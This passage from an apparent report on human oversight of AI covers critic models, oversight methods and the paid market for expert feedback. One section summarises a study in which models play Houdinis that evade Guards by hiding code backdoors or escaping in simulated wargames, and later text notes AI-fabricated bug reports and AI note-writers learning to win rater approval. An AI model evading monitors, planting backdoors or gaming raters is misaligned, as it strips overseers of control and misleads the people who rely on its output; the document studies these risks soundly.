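In a third arrangement, contractors edited CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. People therefore contributed mostly by removing false alarms, which is useful because an invented bug can turn a good program into a bad training example. But an editor who rarely adds comments will catch few of the bugs the critic missed. Jain and colleagues similarly note that CriticGPT beat individual people but did not help the team do better than the AI alone.

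This experiment was closer to production conditions than the debate studies. Most of the programs came from OpenAI's own RLHF data, and CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that contractors had rated "flawless". The critic would evidently have been useful in labelling, but this does not establish that OpenAI used it routinely.

Researchers have since tested critics on work that is harder to grade than code. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a system that simulates behavioural experiments wrote critiques of the experiments' designs. Its critiques scored an average of 2.44 out of 3, against 1.53 for human critiques. Four of the paper's authors did the rating, so an independent panel might find a smaller gap.

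Giving reviewers the same critique can also make their judgments less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers, who had worked separately, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is far too small to prove anything, but the pattern fits Shi and colleagues' finding that raters were less accurate when they saw a model's wrong suggestions.

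### Ruling out answers in one field

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from experts' judgments that particular answers are wrong, even if nobody knows any of the right answers.

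Suppose each question has K options, one of which is correct, and an expert has ruled out one of the wrong ones. Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it cannot have picked that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. If the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

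q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a model choosing among four options picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The paper writes the formula as (K − 1) × (share avoided) − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and the share avoided is how often the model avoids the ruled-out one. In the example, that is 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is also 70%.

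The formula depends heavily on the even draw. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama ensure this by assigning one specialist to each option, choosing a specialist at random for each question and asking only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. A hospital would normally send a case to whichever specialist seemed most relevant, so the ruled-out options would tend to be plausible mistakes, which the model is also likely to make. In the extreme case, a model with 70% accuracy would pick the ruled-out option every time it was wrong. Then q would be 30%, and the formula would put the model's accuracy at 10%. If specialists ruled out only absurd options that the model never chose, the formula would give 100%.

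Specialists also have to be right. If 5% of the rulings in the example wrongly excluded the correct answer, q would rise to 13% and the estimate would fall to 61%.

Each ruling carries less information than a known answer, so a developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of n known answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rulings, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. Replacing 100 known answers takes about 386 rulings in the four-option example, and 7,100 for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions. The method also needs a specialist for every option, although only one of them has to work on each question.

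If all the specialists are available, a developer testing a single model would learn more by asking the one responsible for the option the model chose, because that person's yes or no settles whether the answer is right. In the four-option example, a randomly chosen specialist would expose only half of the model's errors, either by rejecting the model's option or by confirming a different one. Choosing specialists at random makes more sense when a developer wants to collect rulings once and use them to test many models.

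The researchers generated the rulings from known answers, so the experiments tested the mathematics but not the experts. On a set of medical abstracts, accuracy was 68.8% with the rulings, close to the 70.4% with ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, it was 10.8% with the rulings and 19.4% with ordinary labels, which shows how unreliable the method becomes with many options and little data. The researchers also used rulings to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat several hand-built ones. They tried two ways of scoring with the rulings and reported whichever did better, so that advantage may be somewhat inflated. A trial with working specialists would need to measure how often they are wrong and how often a case falls between two fields.

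### Checking one detail at a time

A person can also narrow the job by checking small parts of an argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim that the reviewer could not have produced. In their example, a conference organiser checks a model's schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing each with fixed records of speakers and rooms. The organiser can reject the schedule if a single check fails.

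If a flawed schedule passes each check 80% of the time, it would pass 14 checks in a row only about 4% of the time. But if the organiser wrongly rejects a perfect schedule on 2% of checks, that schedule would pass all 14 only about 75% of the time. Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Rare flaws are much harder to catch, because a schedule with one conflict among 1,000 requirements would pass almost every random check.

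One patient person with little specialist knowledge can do this job, but it works only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Checks on a schedule or a calculation can meet that condition, but checks on a business strategy probably can't. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc used only models in their simulations, so their theory still needs measurements of how often people make mistakes and how quickly they tire.

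### When the gap in ability grows

All these methods have to keep working as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast oversight weakens by having models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the chance that the Guard wins is

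1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

A Guard with the same score as its Houdini opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model has separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini, as well as a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The researchers fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the Guard's general score is 400 points below Houdini's.

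| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge has almost no advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, even though debate has by far the highest score. The other figures should also be treated with caution because they come from the fitted lines. In the actual backdoor matches, even the strongest attackers did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards.

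The estimates assume that the overseer gets help. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The estimates use the number of steps that worked best for each game. Adding steps narrows the gap between models, which makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 70% of the time succeed together only 49% of the time.

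In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. If people follow the same pattern, paying for more skilled contributors would improve the judging of debates more than the search for hidden flaws in code. It is far from certain that they do, since every player was a model from 2025 or earlier, and the Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to.

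A model's general score can rise with each release, while a contributor's ability changes slowly, so the gap between them tends to widen. Nested oversight addresses this by having models do most of the supervising. A few experts might be enough to check the first trusted model, and most of today's contributors would have no part in the chain. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, but warn that errors in a real chain could compound. If the experts missed a fault in the first model, it could affect every later judgement, and they would be even less able to recognise it in a stronger system.

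## Evidence from the commercial market for expert feedback

Developers' spending on human judgement is growing quickly, and they have not yet cut their use of people down to a few experts at the start of a chain of models. Much of the money goes through companies that recruit, check and pay contributors for them. Sacra's investment research profile *Mercor* estimates that customers were paying one of these companies, Mercor in San Francisco, at an annual rate of about $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. This trade is the closest yet to the open market that Miller and Drexler imagined. Many people sell what they know at many different prices, although a few large developers do most of the buying.

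### From an order to a dataset

A project starts when a developer orders data from a data company to improve a model at some kind of work. The data company finds the contributors, gives them instructions, has other people review their work, and delivers the finished dataset.

Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors, describes how Mercor recruits. An AI voice agent interviews each applicant by video for 20 minutes about their experience and field. Anyone chosen for a project then goes through identity and background checks and signs an agreement covering confidentiality and the assignment of intellectual property. Contributors therefore sell their work outright and have little basis for claiming royalties from a model trained on it.

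凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes one Mercor project. Several hundred people were writing questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the developer only "the client", and a contributor whom the article calls Katya never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for.

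AI companies have spent billions of dollars on written standards like these for work that can't be tested automatically, such as financial analyses or advertisements. A judge model can reuse a rubric, so Katya's few hours of work could affect far more training than a preference label would, although she would not see any of that training.

By 2026, about two-thirds of what customers paid Mercor went to contractors. At that rate, a developer pays about $128 for an hour that earns a contributor $85, the average Contrary Research gives for October 2025. The difference covers recruitment, checking, software and profit. Through Mercor, developers also get knowledge they would struggle to buy directly. Sacra points out that banks and law firms are unlikely to give their working methods to AI companies that could automate their business, but their former employees can sell what they remember.

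Verifying contributors' identities is difficult at this scale. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money. Customers would still want to know whether the judgements they received came from the experts they thought they had paid for.

### From mass labelling to specialists

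Scale AI started in 2016 and grew by organising large numbers of contractors to label text and images. It later added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale.

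OpenAI may have left Scale because it did not want a competitor to see what data it was ordering, but a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had already been winding the work down because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could supply. Google left too. Mercor, Surge AI and other suppliers picked up much of the business, so part of their growth in 2025 came from Scale's loss rather than from new demand for human judgement.

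Mercor is the only one of the five best-known suppliers with detailed public figures for late 2026. The figures for the others come from Contrary Research and are older.

| Company | What it sells | Latest public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Specialists' answers, rubrics, benchmarks and training environments | Customer payments at a rate of $3 billion a year, October 2026 (estimate); $20 billion valuation, November 2026 |
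| Surge AI | Preference data, rubrics and training environments | More than $1.2 billion in revenue, 2024; about a million annotators |
| Scale AI | Labelling, synthetic data and evaluation | About $870 million in revenue, 2024; Meta has owned 49% since June 2025 |
| Turing | Programmers' work and training environments | About $300 million in annualised revenue; $2.2 billion valuation, March 2025 |
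| Handshake | Expert data from a student and graduate job network | 18 million students and alumni; entered the AI data business in 2025 |

Surge and Scale were both far larger than Mercor in 2024, when Mercor ended the year with revenue at an annual rate of $34.6 million. Surge may still be comparable in size to Mercor, but it has never needed outside investors and so has had less reason to publish its results.

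Investors are backing smaller suppliers as well. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Another recruiter of experts, micro1, grew from $7 million to over $100 million in annualised revenue during 2025. Prolific supplied the ordinary participants for several of the experiments on raters, but experts now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

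### What Mercor's revenue measures

In July 2026, The Information published figures from a Mercor financial document in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A Chinese account of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of the year. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

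Mercor's revenue averaged about $102 million a month over the first six months of the year, much less than the headline rates suggest. The headlines use annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that the annualised figure had passed $2 billion in June, which means about $167 million for that month. An annualised figure fairly describes a fast-growing company's latest month, but revenue will stay at that rate only if projects that may run for only a few weeks keep being replaced.

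Mercor's figures also count everything customers pay, including the share that goes to contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so they overstate what the company keeps. They are more useful as a measure of demand for human judgement, since contractors received two-thirds of the $614 million, or about $409 million in six months (roughly $2.3 million a day).

The number of people who shared this money is less clear. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If all five million had shared the $409 million equally, each would have received about $82 for half a year. Only about 30,000 work in a given week.

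Mercor has said that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or a little over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. The total is plausible for the middle of 2026, when two-thirds of revenue at a $2 billion annual rate would have been about $3.7 million a day. Contrary Research's figures for October 2025, $1.5 million a day among 30,000 people, average $50 each, or about 35 minutes of work at the same rate.

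These averages probably combine some people working full time with many who do a few hours and leave, but they still suggest that the work is part-time or irregular for a large share of contributors. The headcount of 30,000 is doubtful, because it appears in accounts about a year apart, while payouts more than doubled. Either each contributor was doing more paid work, or the later figure was out of date.

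### Advertised pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by PYMNTS. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers the market more broadly, using public listings from the platforms the board tracks. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. It compares the median rate on each platform.

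| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms hire in different places. When AITraining.jobs compared only roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. In the combined category of law, medicine and finance, Surge advertised $300 and Volga Partners $24, a ratio of 12.5.

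The categories are broad, so a surgeon and a bookkeeper can appear under the same heading. A platform with few listings can also have an unusual median rate. But if part of the pay gap remains for people with the same skills, the market is not working very well for them. Contributors have to pass an interview and several checks before seeing much of a project, which makes it hard to shop around for a better rate.

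Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings. A role at $180 an hour that provides three hours of work in a month pays $540, while one at $40 an hour that provides 80 hours pays $3,200. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week. This comparison covers only two people, and the job board's data cannot be used to determine how common such differences are. The data exclude platforms the board doesn't track, roles with no stated rate and work offered by private invitation.

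Pay also depends on the supply of workers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who face a poor job market. When many qualified people need work, a data company can fill its projects without raising rates, even if developers are ordering more. A fall in pay would be weak evidence that developers had stopped valuing human judgement.

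### How long a task lasts

Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Within days, Mercor offered her another job, grading conversations between a chatbot and its users. Mercor could earn revenue from both projects and report steady growth even though Katya could not know when her next project would come.

Some contractors report that once a model has learned a kind of task, that work becomes unavailable and harder tasks replace it. This is to be expected, since developers want tasks that their models complete only some of the time.

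Mercor's own benchmarks progressed similarly. In October 2025 it released APEX, a set of 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine that would each take a professional one to eight hours. About 100 experts helped build it, and the grading rubrics averaged 29 criteria. The best model, GPT-5, scored 64.2%. Three months later Mercor released APEX-Agents, in which models had to work through long projects in simulated workplaces. Every model tested completed less than a quarter of the tasks on its first attempt. Moving from answers to whole projects gave experts new things to specify and grade.

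The new tasks also served as training material. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 examples of Mercor's agent data ranked first in the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, completing 26.6% of tasks on the first attempt. Although that score was still low, it shows that Mercor was selling both the test that measured a weakness and the data to correct it.

Mercor argues that plenty of work remains. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks against official lists of American occupations and tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions, and the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 occupations among healthcare practitioners.

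This count probably exaggerates the work left for contributors. It includes only public benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so it leaves out private tests and rubrics that developers have already bought. Many of the uncovered tasks are physical, and others may be too rare or too cheap for anyone to pay for a test. Mercor also sells benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

Foody also claims, more broadly, that demand for specialist knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. Mercor's revenue rose steeply over two years in which models improved a great deal, which is consistent with this claim. But two years of growth is equally consistent with the simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, in which pay for human work rises for a while before collapsing.

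Mercor's own forecasts are more informative. According to 茄子, the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain the main direct cost, their share of each $100 that customers spend would fall from about $67 to $44 at most. Contributors as a group would still earn more if revenue grew by more than about half, as Mercor clearly expects, but the company is telling investors that it will need less human work for each dollar of revenue.

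In July 2026 Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications as training environments for agents. Some researchers expect such environments, with their automatic graders, to replace human feedback in certain settings, so Deeptune's business could reduce demand for Mercor's main product.

### When a client ends the work

In 2025 GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned software company, laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* summarizes a Wired investigation of the case. Many of those affected were "super raters", a job that required a master's degree or a doctorate. They were on two pay tiers, and some had complained about pay and conditions and tried to form a union earlier in the year.

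The layoffs have at least three possible explanations. GlobalLogic told some raters that the project was in a "ramp-down". Many raters believed that the company was punishing them for complaining, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. Wired also described documents about automating the rating, and some raters feared that their work was training the system that would replace them. Google responded that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

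These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Tom's Hardware notes that it was unclear whether the rating model was good enough to replace the raters. Showing that automation caused the layoffs would require knowing who or what rated the same kinds of answers afterwards. The case shows that raters had little job security, even with advanced degrees and work on a major product. They were also far from the decisions that mattered, since they worked for one company while judging another's products.

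A few days before those layoffs became public, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it was cutting about a third of its data annotation team, more than 500 people, which it presented as a move towards specialist AI trainers. This fits the wider shift away from general labelling and may have created jobs for other people. But a developer's continued need for human judgement did not help generalists who lost work unless the developer still needed the kind of judgement they could provide.

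Work can also stop for reasons unrelated to models or raters. In March 2026 attackers compromised Mercor through LiteLLM, software it used, and Meta suspended all its projects with the company. Meta had not resumed them by late July, according to 茄子, and The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* treated Meta as a lost customer. The suspension would have stopped the contributors' judgement from reaching Meta even if they were accurate, careful and still better than any available model.

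With so few large buyers, one such decision can affect many people. Mercor is trying to find more buyers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company intends to open an office in Asia and seek customers there, including Chinese developers. Mercor also expects start-ups and large companies in other industries to bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers do by 2028. If that happens, contributors will depend less on any single developer, though they may still depend on Mercor.

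### Demand and control

High prices are good evidence that developers still lack something people can supply. A company has little reason to pay $300 an hour for a lawyer's criteria if a model can write equally good ones for a few cents. On the three tests for a meaningful role, the market is evidence that some human judgement is informative and that demand for it has lasted through several generations of models. It is much weaker evidence about whether that judgement changes what a developer trains or releases.

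A pharmacist might write a rubric that penalises answers recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. The developer might use it to train the next model to avoid the mistake. It might make the rubric a release test and hold back any model that fails. Or it might drop the rubric because training on it lowered the model's scores elsewhere. The pharmacist's pay and the data company's revenue are the same in each case, so neither is evidence of whether her work restrained anything.

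Work on safety pays about as much as work on capability. Among roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median of $90 an hour for red-teaming and AI safety, and the same median for mathematics and science. Although the two groups do different things for a developer, pay for both seems to depend on how scarce the skill is.

Mercor's newer business with ordinary companies comes closer to oversight. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other chief executive, argues that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on the policies and unusual cases of a particular business. Mercor therefore builds each customer a private benchmark from the customer's own work, and the customer can use the results to decide whether to trust an agent with a job. An expert who sets a demanding standard could keep an unreliable agent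 out of use. The customer has good reason to want an honest result because it will have to deal with the agent's mistakes.

However, the same benchmark is also the starting point for further training. If a company trains its agent on cases much like those in the test, a higher score may come from practice at the test and be a poor guide to how the agent handles cases the experts did not think of. Keeping some cases hidden from training would help, as would having people who did not write the training material grade the final version. This work is also a small part of the trade for now. Companies that do not build foundation models supplied only about 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026.

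## Evidence from open contests and crowdsourced feedback

Mercor chooses who works on a project, and its customers decide what to do with the results. Other systems are open to anyone and publish at least some of their rules, so outsiders can see who earns money, who makes decisions and what happens when AI joins. In some of these systems, people produce answers and compete directly with AI, while in others they judge work regardless of whether a person or an AI produced it.

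### Forecasting against machines

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the chances of future events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. Its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to new and experienced forecasters and has $5,000 in prizes for fall 2026. Bots, programs that forecast on their own, can also enter.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Cup. No AI had won it before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The contest had been close. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was ahead, but people were second and third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems then held five of the top ten places.

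A high rank in the Cup partly reflects persistence, because a bot can answer every question and most people don't. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of the bots Metaculus ran itself ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Persistence cannot fully explain the later win, though, because the winning bot also finished ahead of the most persistent people.

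Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which professional forecasters answer some of the questions from a bot tournament each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
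| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The score depends on the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the bots' probability. If the professionals gave the correct outcome 80%, a lead of 20 points means the bots gave it about 65.5%, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 79.8%.

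The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Scores vary so much from question to question that either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before.

Human forecasters may lose paid work even if AI only matches their performance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional records, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Metaculus now pays people to automate forecasting through its *FutureEval* programme, in which bot developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year.

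Forecasts are scored against actual events, so the contest needs no panel of human judges. Staff still write the questions and rule on unclear outcomes, but this is much less work than making all the forecasts. People may keep a larger role where forecasts cannot be scored this way. Alexander considers it an open question whether AI is as good at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If that election result never happens, the forecast cannot be scored.

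### A token market for predictions

The hedge fund Numerai uses a similar contest to choose its investments. It gives away stock market data with the names of companies and measurements disguised. Participants train programs on the data and submit predictions of which shares will do better than others. To earn anything, they must stake some of the fund's crypto token, Numeraire. Some weeks later, Numerai scores the predictions against how the shares performed. It pays more tokens for good predictions and destroys part of the stake for bad ones.

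Numerai's scoring formula rewards a program for its accuracy and for what it adds to the combined prediction of all the staked programs. Someone who copies a popular method may be accurate but will add almost nothing. The formula resembles the peer-prediction scheme that pays contributors only for what their answers add to a model's answers, except that Numerai can check predictions against share prices.

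At Numerai, programs make the predictions and their human owners collect the tokens, much as Miller and Drexler imagined for agoric software. Numerai doesn't pay anyone to judge companies, and its disguised data makes it almost impossible to use knowledge of a particular business. People contribute by choosing and maintaining a method, which AI can increasingly do too. Owners also have little control over the fund, since Numerai chooses the data, sets the formula and decides what to trade.

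### Paying for local knowledge

People are harder to replace when they can supply knowledge that models lack. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) is a test of regional knowledge with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. Some contributors came through research communities such as Masakhane and SomosNLP. The questions came mainly from local exams, including school papers and driving tests. Native speakers corrected errors in the extracted text and removed questions that depended on pictures.

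Contributors of new material could choose between money and co-authorship of the paper. The basic rate rose from $0.50 a question for 300 to 500 questions to $0.70 for 1,201 to 2,000. Papers that needed manual preparation earned another 5 cents a question, and covering more subjects added 5% or 10% to the total. A person who prepared 1,000 questions across three subjects would receive

1,000 × ($0.65 + $0.05) × 1.10 = $770

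After the first 2,000 questions, the project paid only $50 per 1,000, or 5 cents a question, so one person with a huge archive could not use up much of the budget. Co-authorship may be worth more than $770 to a young researcher but is worth little to a driving instructor. Neither option includes a royalty, and the finished dataset is public, so developers can use it without paying the contributors again.

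The results suggest that this knowledge is still scarce. Romanou and colleagues separated well-documented facts about a region from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments and folk practices. Four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the local facts. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4% on the well-documented facts and 75.2% on the local ones.

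Speakers of 91 languages supplied and corrected the questions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified them all and translated them into English. Two experts in AI then classified 100 of the questions without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 76, and the model matched them on 68 of those. That is reasonable agreement, but the experts worked from the model's English translations, so they were unlikely to notice if it had misunderstood a question. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that people did not fully check the translations.

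### What happened to curl's bug bounty

At curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, people lost paid work as producers while their work as judges grew. Curl is built into phones, cars and televisions, so a security flaw in it can affect many people. In April 2019 its maintainers started a bug bounty that rewarded anyone who found such a flaw. It paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

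In earlier years, more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability. The share fell below 5% in 2025, as people submitted problems that language models had made up. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of success, a report that could be produced in minutes was worth about $57 on average to its sender. The maintainers could then spend hours showing that it was wrong.

According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The maintainers also rejected an entry fee somewhat like Miller and Drexler's cash bond, because it would create payment disputes and put off some genuine reporters. They finally ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

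Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, but it was probably not the only cause. Other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, did not see the same rise in reports.

After a month of taking reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, the curl project returned to its old reporting platform, HackerOne, but without the rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). Reports slowed at first, but by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and almost all of them involved AI. The share that identified real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% to 16%, about the same as before the flood of bad reports.

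The end of the bounty should not be credited with this recovery, because AI models improved over the same months, and people from Firefox, git and many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Still, curl now receives more competent reports than it can comfortably handle, though it pays for none of them, and it is short of people to decide which ones matter.

In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The change suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

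The scanner was therefore good at finding problems and poor at judging their importance. Stenberg observes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that human reporters have the same weakness. The maintainers' judgement was informative and changed what they released. If they had approved everything, they would have issued 45 security warnings instead of five and added a new flaw.

The confirmation rate is also low because the maintainers had recently decided to dismiss more of the unlikely cases. They have a reason to be strict, since every confirmed vulnerability creates work for them. But the public system that catalogues vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so another body can list a genuine vulnerability that curl has refused.

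It is less clear that the maintainers can keep this up. For part of October they received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (October 2026). They now limit each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, and Stenberg suspects that some people don't understand the changes their AI agents have written. Since 26 October the maintainers have also handled less serious security reports in public. This lets outsiders help assess the reports, but it also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

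An earlier pause in vulnerability reporting tested whether anyone would pay for this scarce judgement. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Companies worried about the pause could have bought a contract, but *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that none did and concludes that commercial users were not worried.

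This complicates Gans and Goldfarb's argument that automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Checking reports has probably become more valuable at curl, but companies that use curl benefit whether or not they pay. The project still promises in its disclosure policy that a person will acknowledge each report, and it has to rely on volunteers and staff funded by existing customers to do that.

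### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter), gives a crowd the final decision on adding context to misleading posts. Unpaid volunteers write short notes, and other unpaid volunteers rate them. X displays a note as helpful only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The system does not ask raters about their politics. It estimates their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, using a formula that in simplified form is

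predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval from people who were likely to favour the note anyway. Suppose the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1, the overall average is 0.3 and no rater is unusually lenient. All ninety raters on the +1 side rate a note helpful (1), and all ten on the −1 side rate it unhelpful (0). The formula fits these ratings if the note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the −1 side.

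If 80% of each side rate another note helpful, it has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5. X's published rules set the usual threshold at 0.40, so only the second note would appear, even though the first had 90% approval. The real calculation also pulls extreme estimates towards zero, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to pass.

In July 2025 X announced that it would also let AI systems write notes. It left the rating to people, and AI-written notes have to pass the same test as any others. An AI system that writes faster or better than the volunteers could therefore replace them as writers without gaining power to approve its own notes.

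The raters could still lose much of their influence. Li, De and colleagues, who proposed this division of work in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), warned that AI could produce more notes than people have time to rate, and that a polished but misleading note might win approval. AI writers trained on the ratings will learn to produce notes that raters approve of, much as the models did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

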